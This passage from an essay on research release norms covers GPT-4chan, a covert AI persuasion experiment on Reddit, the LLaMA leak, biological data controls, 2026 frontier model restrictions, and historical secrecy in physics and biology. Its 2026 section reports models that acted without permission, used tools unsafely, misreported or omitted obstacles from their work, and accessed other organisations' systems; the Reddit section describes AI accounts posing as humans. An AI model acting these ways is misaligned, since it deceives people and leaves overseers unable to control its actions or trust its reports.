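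Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University wrote a statement condemning Kilcher, and several hundred researchers signed it. They accepted that there were good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but objected that Kilcher had deployed such a model on people without their knowledge. Kilcher called the deployment a prank and challenged his critics to show that it had harmed anyone.

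The signatories had no power over Kilcher, but Hugging Face could restrict access to his model. According to *GPT-4chan the worst AI ever* (2022), it first removed the tool that let visitors try the model in their browsers, and later took stronger measures. By then people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times. Hugging Face eventually blocked further downloads, which made the model harder to find but did not affect the copies people already had.

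Kilcher did not concede the point, so the case doesn't support the idea that condemnation changes the person condemned. The condemnation may have had more effect on the norm. The statement separated training from deployment, and from it, other researchers could learn what they could do with toxic data without losing their colleagues' respect. That rule was more precise than what the field had before. Hugging Face was also developing its own rules. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* describes a code of conduct, content guidelines and a way for any user to comment publicly on a model. Hugging Face had many reasons to want these because it hosts other people's models, and GPT-4chan was at most one of them.

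Leahy had kept his replica of GPT-2 private for the sake of a future norm, but EleutherAI, the group he later co-founded, published the far stronger model that Kilcher used. The group had assessed the risks of releasing a general model and reasonably judged them acceptable, but it could hardly have assessed every use someone might train the model for.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

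Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to test how well AI could change people's opinions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used language models to write more than a thousand comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posed as humans, including one as a rape survivor and another as a black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's users had not agreed to be in an experiment, and its rules forbade undisclosed AI comments.

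The researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators only after the experiment. The moderators complained to the university, made the experiment public in April 2025 and asked the university to prevent publication. An ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, saying this would be out of proportion to the importance of the findings.

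After the outcry grew and Reddit said it was preparing legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish. The university announced that its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on them.

Critics objected to how the researchers had obtained their results, and giving up the paper did not help the people they had deceived. It denied the team credit, which might deter others, but it also denied the public a properly reviewed account of how persuasive AI could be in a real forum. A draft had already circulated, and the press had reported its main claim, that the AI comments changed minds several times as often as human ones, so anyone who hoped to manipulate a forum could learn that much from the news.

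### Persuasion before release and condemnation after it

| Work | Who objected | Who else could act | What happened to it | Later practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy's replica of GPT-2 | Researchers, in conversation | Google, which supplied the computing | Leahy kept the largest model private | He continued to weigh risks, by his own account, and usually published |
| The Brown replica | OpenAI, by its example only | Google again | The students published it | No known change |
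| Voice-to-face paper | Hanna and others on Twitter | NeurIPS, which had already accepted it | It stayed in the proceedings | NeurIPS began ethics review, for several reasons |
| Criminality paper | More than 2,000 signatories | Springer Nature | Springer Nature rejected it, reportedly before the letter | No known change |
| GPT-4chan | Several hundred signatories | Hugging Face | Hugging Face blocked it after a thousand downloads | Hugging Face adopted more rules, perhaps for other reasons |
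| Reddit experiment | Moderators and Reddit | The university, and Reddit through the courts | The researchers gave up publication | The university promised stricter review |

Leahy is the only person in the table who changed course when nobody could have forced him to. The people who persuaded him had an easier task than the critics in the other cases because he had asked for objections, had not yet released the model, and could back down without admitting wrongdoing. Kilcher had already acted in front of a large audience, and his critics were asking him to accept that he deserved censure.

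Timing probably mattered more than politeness. The Zurich team faced at least as much anger as Kilcher did, but it had not yet published, so criticism could still stop publication. Once the Brown students and Kilcher had put their weights online, copies would have stayed in circulation even if they had fully repented, so condemnation could influence only future releases.

That may be enough for Crootof, whose argument is about what the community learns rather than whether the culprit reforms. Case reports can't show much about this, because a researcher who reads about GPT-4chan and quietly drops a similar idea leaves no record, and neither does one who decides to pursue it more discreetly.

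Critics also need to reach the right people, and they often don't. After the Brown release, Analytics India Magazine questioned OpenAI's strategy in its headline, not the students' decision. A researcher following the news in 2019 could have concluded that people are praised for publishing a model and viewed with suspicion for withholding it.

Nearly everything known about such decisions comes from people who announced them. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size copy. If the Brown team was one of six such groups, the other five had still not released their models when Brown's weights became public, and they remain almost unknown. They may have been following the norm, protecting a product or busy with something else. OpenAI could not easily find out, because the conversations touched on proprietary systems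 and it was often unclear whom to ask. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI was largely unable to learn how other groups' replications were progressing.

The well-known cases are also the ones that offended people. People readily object to a racist chatbot or a machine said to recognise criminals, whether or not these are the most dangerous work of their year. A dull paper that makes fraud slightly cheaper has no obvious victim and may get no reaction. The same pressure can also fall on careful researchers with unpopular questions and on those too junior to defend themselves. Leahy, a student with no funding, was lucky to meet people who wanted to argue with him.

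## Laboratories that restrict models and data while others release

A company that restricts a model to approved users depends on them not to share it. In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its large language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. In March, CyberScoop reported, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, and soon anyone could download them. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model.

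Careful vetting makes a leak less likely, but the risk grows with every copy. If each recipient has a 1% chance of passing the files on, the chance of a leak is 26% with 30 recipients, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, with recipients in place of research groups. A leaker need not be malicious. Machine learning researchers had long treated sharing as a duty, and some probably saw Meta's restriction, rather than leaking, as the breach of that duty.

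That June, Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta for a Senate subcommittee, asking in *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* how the company had assessed the risk of the release and what it had done to prevent abuse. The letter contrasted Meta with companies that kept control of their models and never gave users the weights. The criticism did what Crootof expects in one respect, by separating two kinds of restricted access that people might otherwise have treated as equally cautious. It was also aimed at Meta, which had tried to limit access, rather than at whoever leaked the files.

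### Virus data and biological models

Developers can also restrict what a model learns. Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and they can help design drugs or, potentially, dangerous viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, and of the public version of ESM3, a model of proteins, left certain virus sequences out of the training data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that without these sequences, ESM3 was noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses, and Evo 2 did poorly on tasks about the genomes of viruses that infect people.

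Leaving data out protects less when both the model's weights and the missing data are public, because other people may not share the developers' scruples. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, made this point in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). She also said that developers were making their "best guess" about what to exclude because they had no expert guidance on which data were dangerous. Developers who want to comply therefore have no agreed norm to follow.

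Few laboratories have tried to restrict their models or data. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, which were included because they can answer questions about biology. Of these language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the biology-specific models. The published percentages imply that about 17 biology-specific models had a safeguard, and that about six of those were trained on filtered data.

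A low rate of safeguards is not always a failure, since many of these models design proteins or small drug molecules and may need no special protection, and only 23% of the models had open weights. The true rate could also be somewhat higher, because Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the information from papers and its hand check of every safeguard the model reported would not find those the model missed. Developers may also have taken precautions without describing them.

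An earlier Epoch AI count gives no sign that practice was improving. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had safeguards. The two databases chose models differently, so comparing them can't reveal a small change, but it should have revealed a norm that was spreading quickly.

The contrast between 95% and 1.4% is more informative. Both groups could read the same warnings about biological misuse. But large companies build most frontier language models, sell them to the public and deal with governments, while universities produce most biological models and usually present them in papers. Warnings seem to have changed practice mainly where developers had customers, regulators and specialist staff. Language models also reach far more people, so their developers have better reason for caution.

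Safeguards vary in strength even among frontier language models. *BioTIER* (2026) tested how well 52 models refused dangerous biological questions while still answering harmless ones. The best and worst models differed by more than 90 percentage points in how often they refused the dangerous questions, and most models gave a substantive answer to at least some of them. A person refused by one company's model can try another's. However, the benchmark measures refusals, and a permissive model may know too little for its answers to help.

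### Moving the restriction to the data

In *Science* in February 2026, Pannu and her colleagues instead asked governments to limit public access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data", as quoted by Newsmax, and to leave most biological data open. They modelled the proposal on medical privacy, where scientists already accept that they must apply to see identifiable records. The proposal focuses on new data because nobody can withdraw what is already online.

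Press reports say that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues, who include Pannu, write that the researchers endorsed data controls. They did so at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering. The signatories may have agreed on the principle more than on the details.

Bloomfield and colleagues divide data into five levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 4 covers data on altered viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than known natural strains. For the most sensitive data, they recommend trusted research environments, in which approved scientists send their code to a secure computer and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already work this way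 with patient records. A scientist who never receives the data can't leak a copy, which removes the weakness in Meta's arrangement. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay on the secure computer.

The authors acknowledge that they assume a close link between the type of data and what a model can do. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from its genetic sequence, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. If that approach keeps improving, the restricted band would have to widen, which would inconvenience many more scientists. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, considers it an open question how broad the controls need to be.

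Other difficulties are political. An approval system could exclude scientists in poorer countries, and the *Science* paper recommends that governments prevent this. It could also delay research in an epidemic, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a major outbreak. They also argue that securing data could make it safer to publish models openly. That would appeal to supporters of the openness norm, who would lose open access to a small amount of data but keep it for the models.

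The proposal implies doubt about how far voluntary restraint can go. Only a few developers had adopted the norm, so its promoters turned to governments. A law that covers only one country has a similar weakness, because researchers elsewhere could still post equivalent data.

### Who could use the frontier models of 2026

Frontier laboratories restricted models mostly because of the harm the models could do to computer systems. Early in 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that hackers might use it as a weapon. In June it unveiled the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but took both offline within days to comply with a government order that barred foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group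 of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure.

On the same day, OpenAI said it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the Trump administration. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI said publicly that this should not become the long-term default and that it expected a broader release within weeks.

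OpenAI's next restriction followed its internal risk framework. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, while other customers would get a version with tighter limits.

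OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-6 Astra private but published a great deal about the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages and includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. This is close to Crootof's answer to the pretext problem, which is for a laboratory to withhold a system but explain it. The outside tests make the explanation more credible than OpenAI's account of GPT-2, although OpenAI still decides which testers to invite.

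On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Much of the worry was about what the model would do while working for an honest user, whereas the worry over GPT-2 had been how people would use it.

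OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes the safety report. Both models reached the Critical level, and OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky cyber requests. When reporting on their work, both models left out obstacles they had met, and did so more often than GPT-6 Astra. In early tests they were also worse at resisting attempts to get around their rules. OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse and said it was investigating the omissions, which resemble one of the reasons it shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been an improvement on GPT-6.1, but a comparison with GPT-6 can't show that.

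Anthropic had meanwhile made restricted access a standard product. On 9 November it released one model under two names, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 was for general customers, while Mythos 5.2 had fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and was available mainly to organisations that passed a verification programme. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

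| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Mythos 5 | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | The US government and Anthropic |
| June | GPT-5.6 Sol | Customers approved by the government | The US government, by request to OpenAI |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | General customers, with limits on cyber use | OpenAI |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra | No outside customers | OpenAI |
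| November | Mythos 5.2 | Mainly verified organisations | Anthropic |
| November | Anthropic's next frontier models | No general release during the pause | Anthropic |

### Why the laboratories held back

By November the two companies had similar policies, and Anthropic had been the first to warn about cyber capabilities. That fits the idea that one laboratory's restraint set an example for another. But both were building models with similar capabilities under the same government, so they could have reached similar policies independently.

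Government pressure best explains the June decision. An executive order that month described the review of new models as voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government block its main rival's products. OpenAI objected to making the process permanent, which suggests that it complied without believing in the process. Reports of the later decisions mention no government demand. Liability may have influenced those decisions, since both companies had disclosed that test versions of their models had accessed other organisations' systems, but neither company gave liability as a reason in its reported statements.

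Commercial motives are hard to separate from safety with GPT-6.1. A model that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work is both unsafe and a poor product for business customers. OpenAI lost a few weeks of sales but avoided selling a model that might have embarrassed it.

The timing of Anthropic's pause also reduced its commercial cost. The company had released new flagship models three weeks earlier, so it had new products to sell. It had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose on news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's share price is weak evidence of why a company acted, and Amodei described the delays as costly in the essay summarised in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026)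 treats adopting a stricter research norm alone as a coordination problem in which whoever moves first is at a disadvantage. Anthropic's case suggests that this disadvantage can be small for a rich company with a recent product.

A company can also keep using a model that it doesn't sell. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so a better internal model would be valuable even without customers. Keeping a model inside the laboratory therefore doesn't clearly show that the company is making a sacrifice. It also doesn't remove every risk, as Anthropic told Axios. The company has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models.

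Criticism may have played some part. Nolan reports that Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. This is closer to Crootof's mechanism than most of the 2019 cases are, because Anthropic had long wanted that community's approval. But the order of events doesn't establish the cause, and Amodei presented the six-week delay to the company's next training run as a precaution.

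The best sign that the norms have been internalised comes from employees. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some staff thought that certain unreleased models might never be fit for the public, and the options under discussion included keeping future models inside the laboratories. Before any outsider had seen the work, people were asking whether to publish it, as advocates of publication norms wanted. But these were mostly private accounts of a debate, and some of those involved may have spoken to the press because they feared losing that debate.

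### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a model protects people only until a comparable one is freely available. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that range applied to GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September, freely available models would match its performance on cyber tasks between January and April 2027.

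This projection is rough because the measured gap between two models depends on the test and the starting date. A model can catch up on average while remaining behind in the skill that matters most. If a laboratory keeps a model private for three months before releasing it, counting from the release date leaves out the three months when only the laboratory and its partners could use it.

The laboratories don't control the length of the lag either. Keeping their weights private prevents the lag from falling to zero, but its length then depends on how fast others can train a similar model and whether they publish it. Some may stop publishing for their own reasons. In November, Alibaba released its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without downloadable weights. A competitor that keeps its weights private only to make money lengthens the lag as much as one that does so on principle.

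A four-month lag can be useful in computer security because developers can fix flaws in their software before attackers have an equally capable model. In one outside evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. If a company needs six weeks to produce a repair and its customers need another six to install it, a four-month lag leaves about five weeks to find the flaw, and a seven-month lag leaves about 18.

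Many organisations take longer than that to install patches, and some old equipment never gets them. Publishing a patch can even increase the danger for these users, because attackers can learn from it that a flaw exists. OpenAI tested its models on flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded in 50.5%, at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. Within eleven weeks, this cheaper model had overtaken GPT-6 Astra, the first model to require the special precautions. Defenders who prepare for one restricted model may therefore not finish before its successor arrives.

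Restrictions can also waste the lag by keeping defenders out. OpenAI acknowledges that its tighter limits hinder some legitimate research into security flaws, and that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Verification programmes are supposed to solve this, but a large bank can pass verification more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software used by thousands of companies. By contrast, Anthropic says its Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version. Customers will welcome that, but a company competing to refuse less may also let through more of the requests it meant to block.

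A few months are much less useful against a biological threat, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer than repairing a program. However, restrictions on new biological data could stay effective longer than restrictions on weights. Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological models depends more on the availability and quality of data than on computing. A rival who can't buy the missing measurements has to repeat the experiments, which takes skilled people, suitable laboratories and time. Restricting the data would no longer slow rivals if one laboratory posted equivalent results online.

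## Older disclosure norms in physics, biology and computer security

In 1939 a few physicists tried to stop publication on nuclear chain reactions, but one laboratory in Paris published anyway. Fourteen months later American physicists agreed to censor themselves, and they kept to the agreement until after the Second World War. Biologists and computer security researchers have since developed their own norms, and have had much longer than AI researchers to see what happens when somebody refuses to follow them.

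### Szilard's appeal for secrecy in 1939

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began looking for an element whose atoms would give off two particles when struck by one. Those particles could strike further atoms, and the chain reaction would release enormous energy. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

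British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time. They also suspected that he had taken out the patent to make money. OpenAI faced a similar objection more than 80 years later, that its stated motive was a pretext.

In December 1938 scientists discovered that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction was possible after all. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen.

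Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard later recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if uranium turned out to release neutrons. The surviving letter, dated 2 February 1939, is much vaguer. Szilard wrote that physicists in New York were discussing whether to restrict publication, that they had reached no conclusion, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

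The Columbia group had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. When the French result appeared, he concluded there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. He also thought Joliot would eventually have to withhold his results too, since the Americans could read them while keeping their own from him.

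On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing. This dealt with the fear of being scooped, which Hill and Stein later measured among biologists. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted it could work, and a rival group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers.

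Joliot's group called the proposal very reasonable but too late, and then cabled that they would publish. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and the French feared that others would overtake them and that they would lose funding for research on nuclear power. They doubted that the research could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union. They had also read a mistaken American press report that the Washington group had already announced their discovery. As far as they knew, the proposal came only from two refugees loosely connected to Columbia, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have seemed more plausible.

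Joliot explained in a letter of 19 April that he agreed with the principle of a pact but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. In Granovetter's terms, his threshold was close to 100%. This was defensible, since one publication would have defeated a norm of withholding, but a group that waits for everyone else to join can itself prevent the agreement. Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were then doing this kind of experiment, so even a pact between those two laboratories would have kept the result private for a while.

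The Columbia group gave up and published. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to their government about it, and a British physicist decided to warn his. Joliot had never agreed to the norm, so he had not broken it, but his paper helped to start the state programmes that Szilard had hoped to prevent.

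### How American physicists came to censor themselves

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States mostly continued. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper, which calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He also persuaded a graduate student to withhold a finished thesis. Szilard knew that withholding work was harder on scientists without a reputation, and proposed paying young physicists extra for papers they did not publish. When he asked the government's uranium committee for help that April, a naval observer suggested that scientists censor themselves.

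Fermi had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down and sustain a chain reaction. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he complied when George Pegram, the group's administrative head, made the same request. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and switched to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Secrecy could still help after the failure of 1939 because the most valuable facts had not yet been discovered.

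In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had turned uranium into a new element, neptunium. Producing neptunium was the first step towards making plutonium for a bomb, but neither of them had seen the connection. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and Weart writes that the protest helped settle the question of secrecy.

This comes close to what Crootof describes, since critics objected to a particular publication and the norm became firmer. McMillan also co-authored the first report on plutonium, which the journal received in January 1941 and withheld for the rest of the war, so he is a rare example of a criticised researcher whose next important result stayed private. However, he had missed a danger rather than offered a bad excuse, and the protest gave him information he needed. The campaign for censorship had also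 begun before the letter that drew the protest. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the bomb project, dates the physicist Gregory Breit's proposal for a censorship committee to April 1940, and Weart puts it at about the beginning of June.

Breit wrote to the editors of scientific journals and asked them to send him any doubtful paper on fission. He circulated each one to a small committee of physicists, who decided whether it should be published, and told the editor their decision. The committee approved harmless papers and showed sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. The committee was part of a larger body that covered every field of possible military interest. No law required anyone to take part. Smyth describes the cooperation as complete, but he was writing an official history at the end of a victorious war and was unlikely to dwell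 on reluctance.

The people who had rejected secrecy in 1939 accepted it in 1940 mainly because the situation had changed. German troops were defeating France as Breit wrote his letters. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The war also gave most physicists a common enemy, and according to Smyth, so many of them soon joined military projects that the committee had almost no papers left to judge. After that, secrecy no longer depended on many separate decisions to withhold papers.

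Breit had promised that authors would eventually get credit, with each paper's original date and a note about their public spirit. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reports that in March 1946 John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, prepared to print 18 letters and articles that their authors had voluntarily withheld. He consulted the authors, who were in favour, and the president of the American Physical Society, who thought further delay would only harm research. The reports on plutonium appeared in April 1946, more than five years after the journal had received the first of them. McMillan and his colleague Glenn Seaborg shared a Nobel Prize in 1951, so they evidently did not lose priority because of the delay.

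Secrecy on this scale is hard to hide. TIME reported during the war that American science had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. A researcher who withholds an AI result today may leave a similar clue if everyone else in a small field also stops publishing.

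### Recombinant DNA: from a moratorium to federal rules

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy a gene. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course about her plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. One of her instructors, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread harmful genes. He called her supervisor, Paul Berg, who dropped the experiment. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* traces the events from this call to the rules that governed the whole field.

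By 1973 gene splicing had become much easier, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers. The academy turned to Berg, whose committee published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments until they understood the risks better. The people asking for restraint were among those best placed to do the experiments, and Berg's committee included four other past or future Nobel laureates. Szilard had lacked that advantage. Cook-Deegan knows of no violation of the moratorium.

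It also did not last long. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and recommended that most of the work resume under precautions. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, almost immediately adopted their draft as interim rules. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) explains the full guidelines, which followed in 1976. They prohibited some experiments and assigned the others to one of four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves. Many experiments also required bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

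The guidelines governed how biologists did experiments but left them free to publish the results, so they are a better precedent for reviewing AI projects early than for withholding finished models. But the biologists faced the same difficulty as any group adopting a new norm, because the work was exciting, the danger was uncertain and whoever finished first would be famous.

The first breach came in early 1977, when two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) copied rat genes, including the gene for insulin, using a carrier molecule that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. One of them, Axel Ullrich, had been in the country for six months and apparently did not know the difference between approval and certification. He had heard about the committee's decision through two telephone calls. The laboratory destroyed the bacteria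 containing the insulin gene, repeated the experiment with a certified carrier and announced its success in May without mentioning the breach.

A reporter for *Science* revealed the breach in September. The Harvard Crimson (1977) then reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their mistake. That claim is hard to accept because, according to Cook-Deegan's chronology, Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the carrier was not certified but destroyed the bacteria six weeks later, on 19 March. The Senate held hearings, but UCSF and the NIH took no further action. In a later patent case, a federal judge relied on facts that their investigations had not uncovered.

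The breach did no physical harm. The carrier was safer than others that the rules permitted, and the NIH certified it that July. Cook-Deegan thinks the breach happened at UCSF mainly because the laboratory was so advanced. Among competing groups, the leaders reach the limits of a rule first and have the most to lose by waiting for official approval.

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had helped to write the guidelines, but he publicly called the dangers imaginary. When an environmental group found that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, the NIH suspended his funding for this research for five months. Investigators concluded that he had followed the safety rules throughout and that only the paperwork was missing. A norm can evidently survive even if a prominent scientist thinks it foolish, as long as he obeys it. The case also shows that publicity can hurt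 an outspoken critic more than a quiet rule-breaker, since the UCSF laboratory had broken the rules and kept its funding.

In July 1980, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the DNA guidelines and the more important rules on research with human subjects. He put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the report on his conduct to certain applications, including any request for NIH money. Cook-Deegan considers the damage to Cline's reputation the main punishment, and a fitting one if he had acted for fame.

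Cline's case did more to improve the rules than the other two. The NIH guidelines had addressed the danger of escaping microbes and were poorly suited to treating patients. After the scandal, a presidential commission examined gene therapy, and the NIH committee drew up more than 100 questions for researchers to answer before they tried it. By the end of 1996 the committee had considered 149 proposals. Critics condemned a defector and the norm became more precise, much as Crootof predicts. But the NIH could also cancel Cline's grants, and no critic of Kilcher or the Brown students had similar power.

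### Why the DNA guidelines held

Talbot reports that institutions with NIH money had to follow the guidelines. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, and several would have extended the rules to private companies. None of the 16 reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Some towns and states passed their own laws. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted the riskier experiments while a panel heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The panel, which included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.

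Many companies followed the guidelines without any legal duty. They may have agreed with the rules, but they also had reason to expect worse ones. Cook-Deegan writes that scientists came to understand that a breach could destroy public trust and threaten everybody's research. When one laboratory's misconduct can lead to a law that binds all the others, each has a selfish reason to want its rivals to comply.

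The NIH also kept relaxing the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated. A revision in December 1978 lowered the required precautions for most experiments and exempted some altogether. After that the NIH amended the rules about every three months. Cook-Deegan believes that scientists would have broken stricter or less flexible rules more often, because the dangers looked increasingly speculative while the rewards kept growing. The norm held partly because it soon required much less of scientists, which is a reason to be careful about attributing its success to their restraint.

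He compares this with American research on human embryos and in vitro fertilisation, where moral objections blocked federal funding for most of two decades. Scientists respected the ban in federally funded work, but private clinics paid for the research themselves, and the government lost its most direct means of supervising it. A funding rule affects only people who need the funds, which includes many academic AI researchers but not the companies that build the most capable models.

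### H5N1 influenza and the attempt to remove details

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Both teams had American government funding, and they submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would help others repeat the experiments.

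The journals held the papers back, and Fouchier's team said it would comply despite its reservations. But researchers developing vaccines or watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds had good reason to see the details, and nobody had a working system for sharing them with those researchers alone. *Science* made its cooperation depend on the government creating one. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. The pause lasted about a year.

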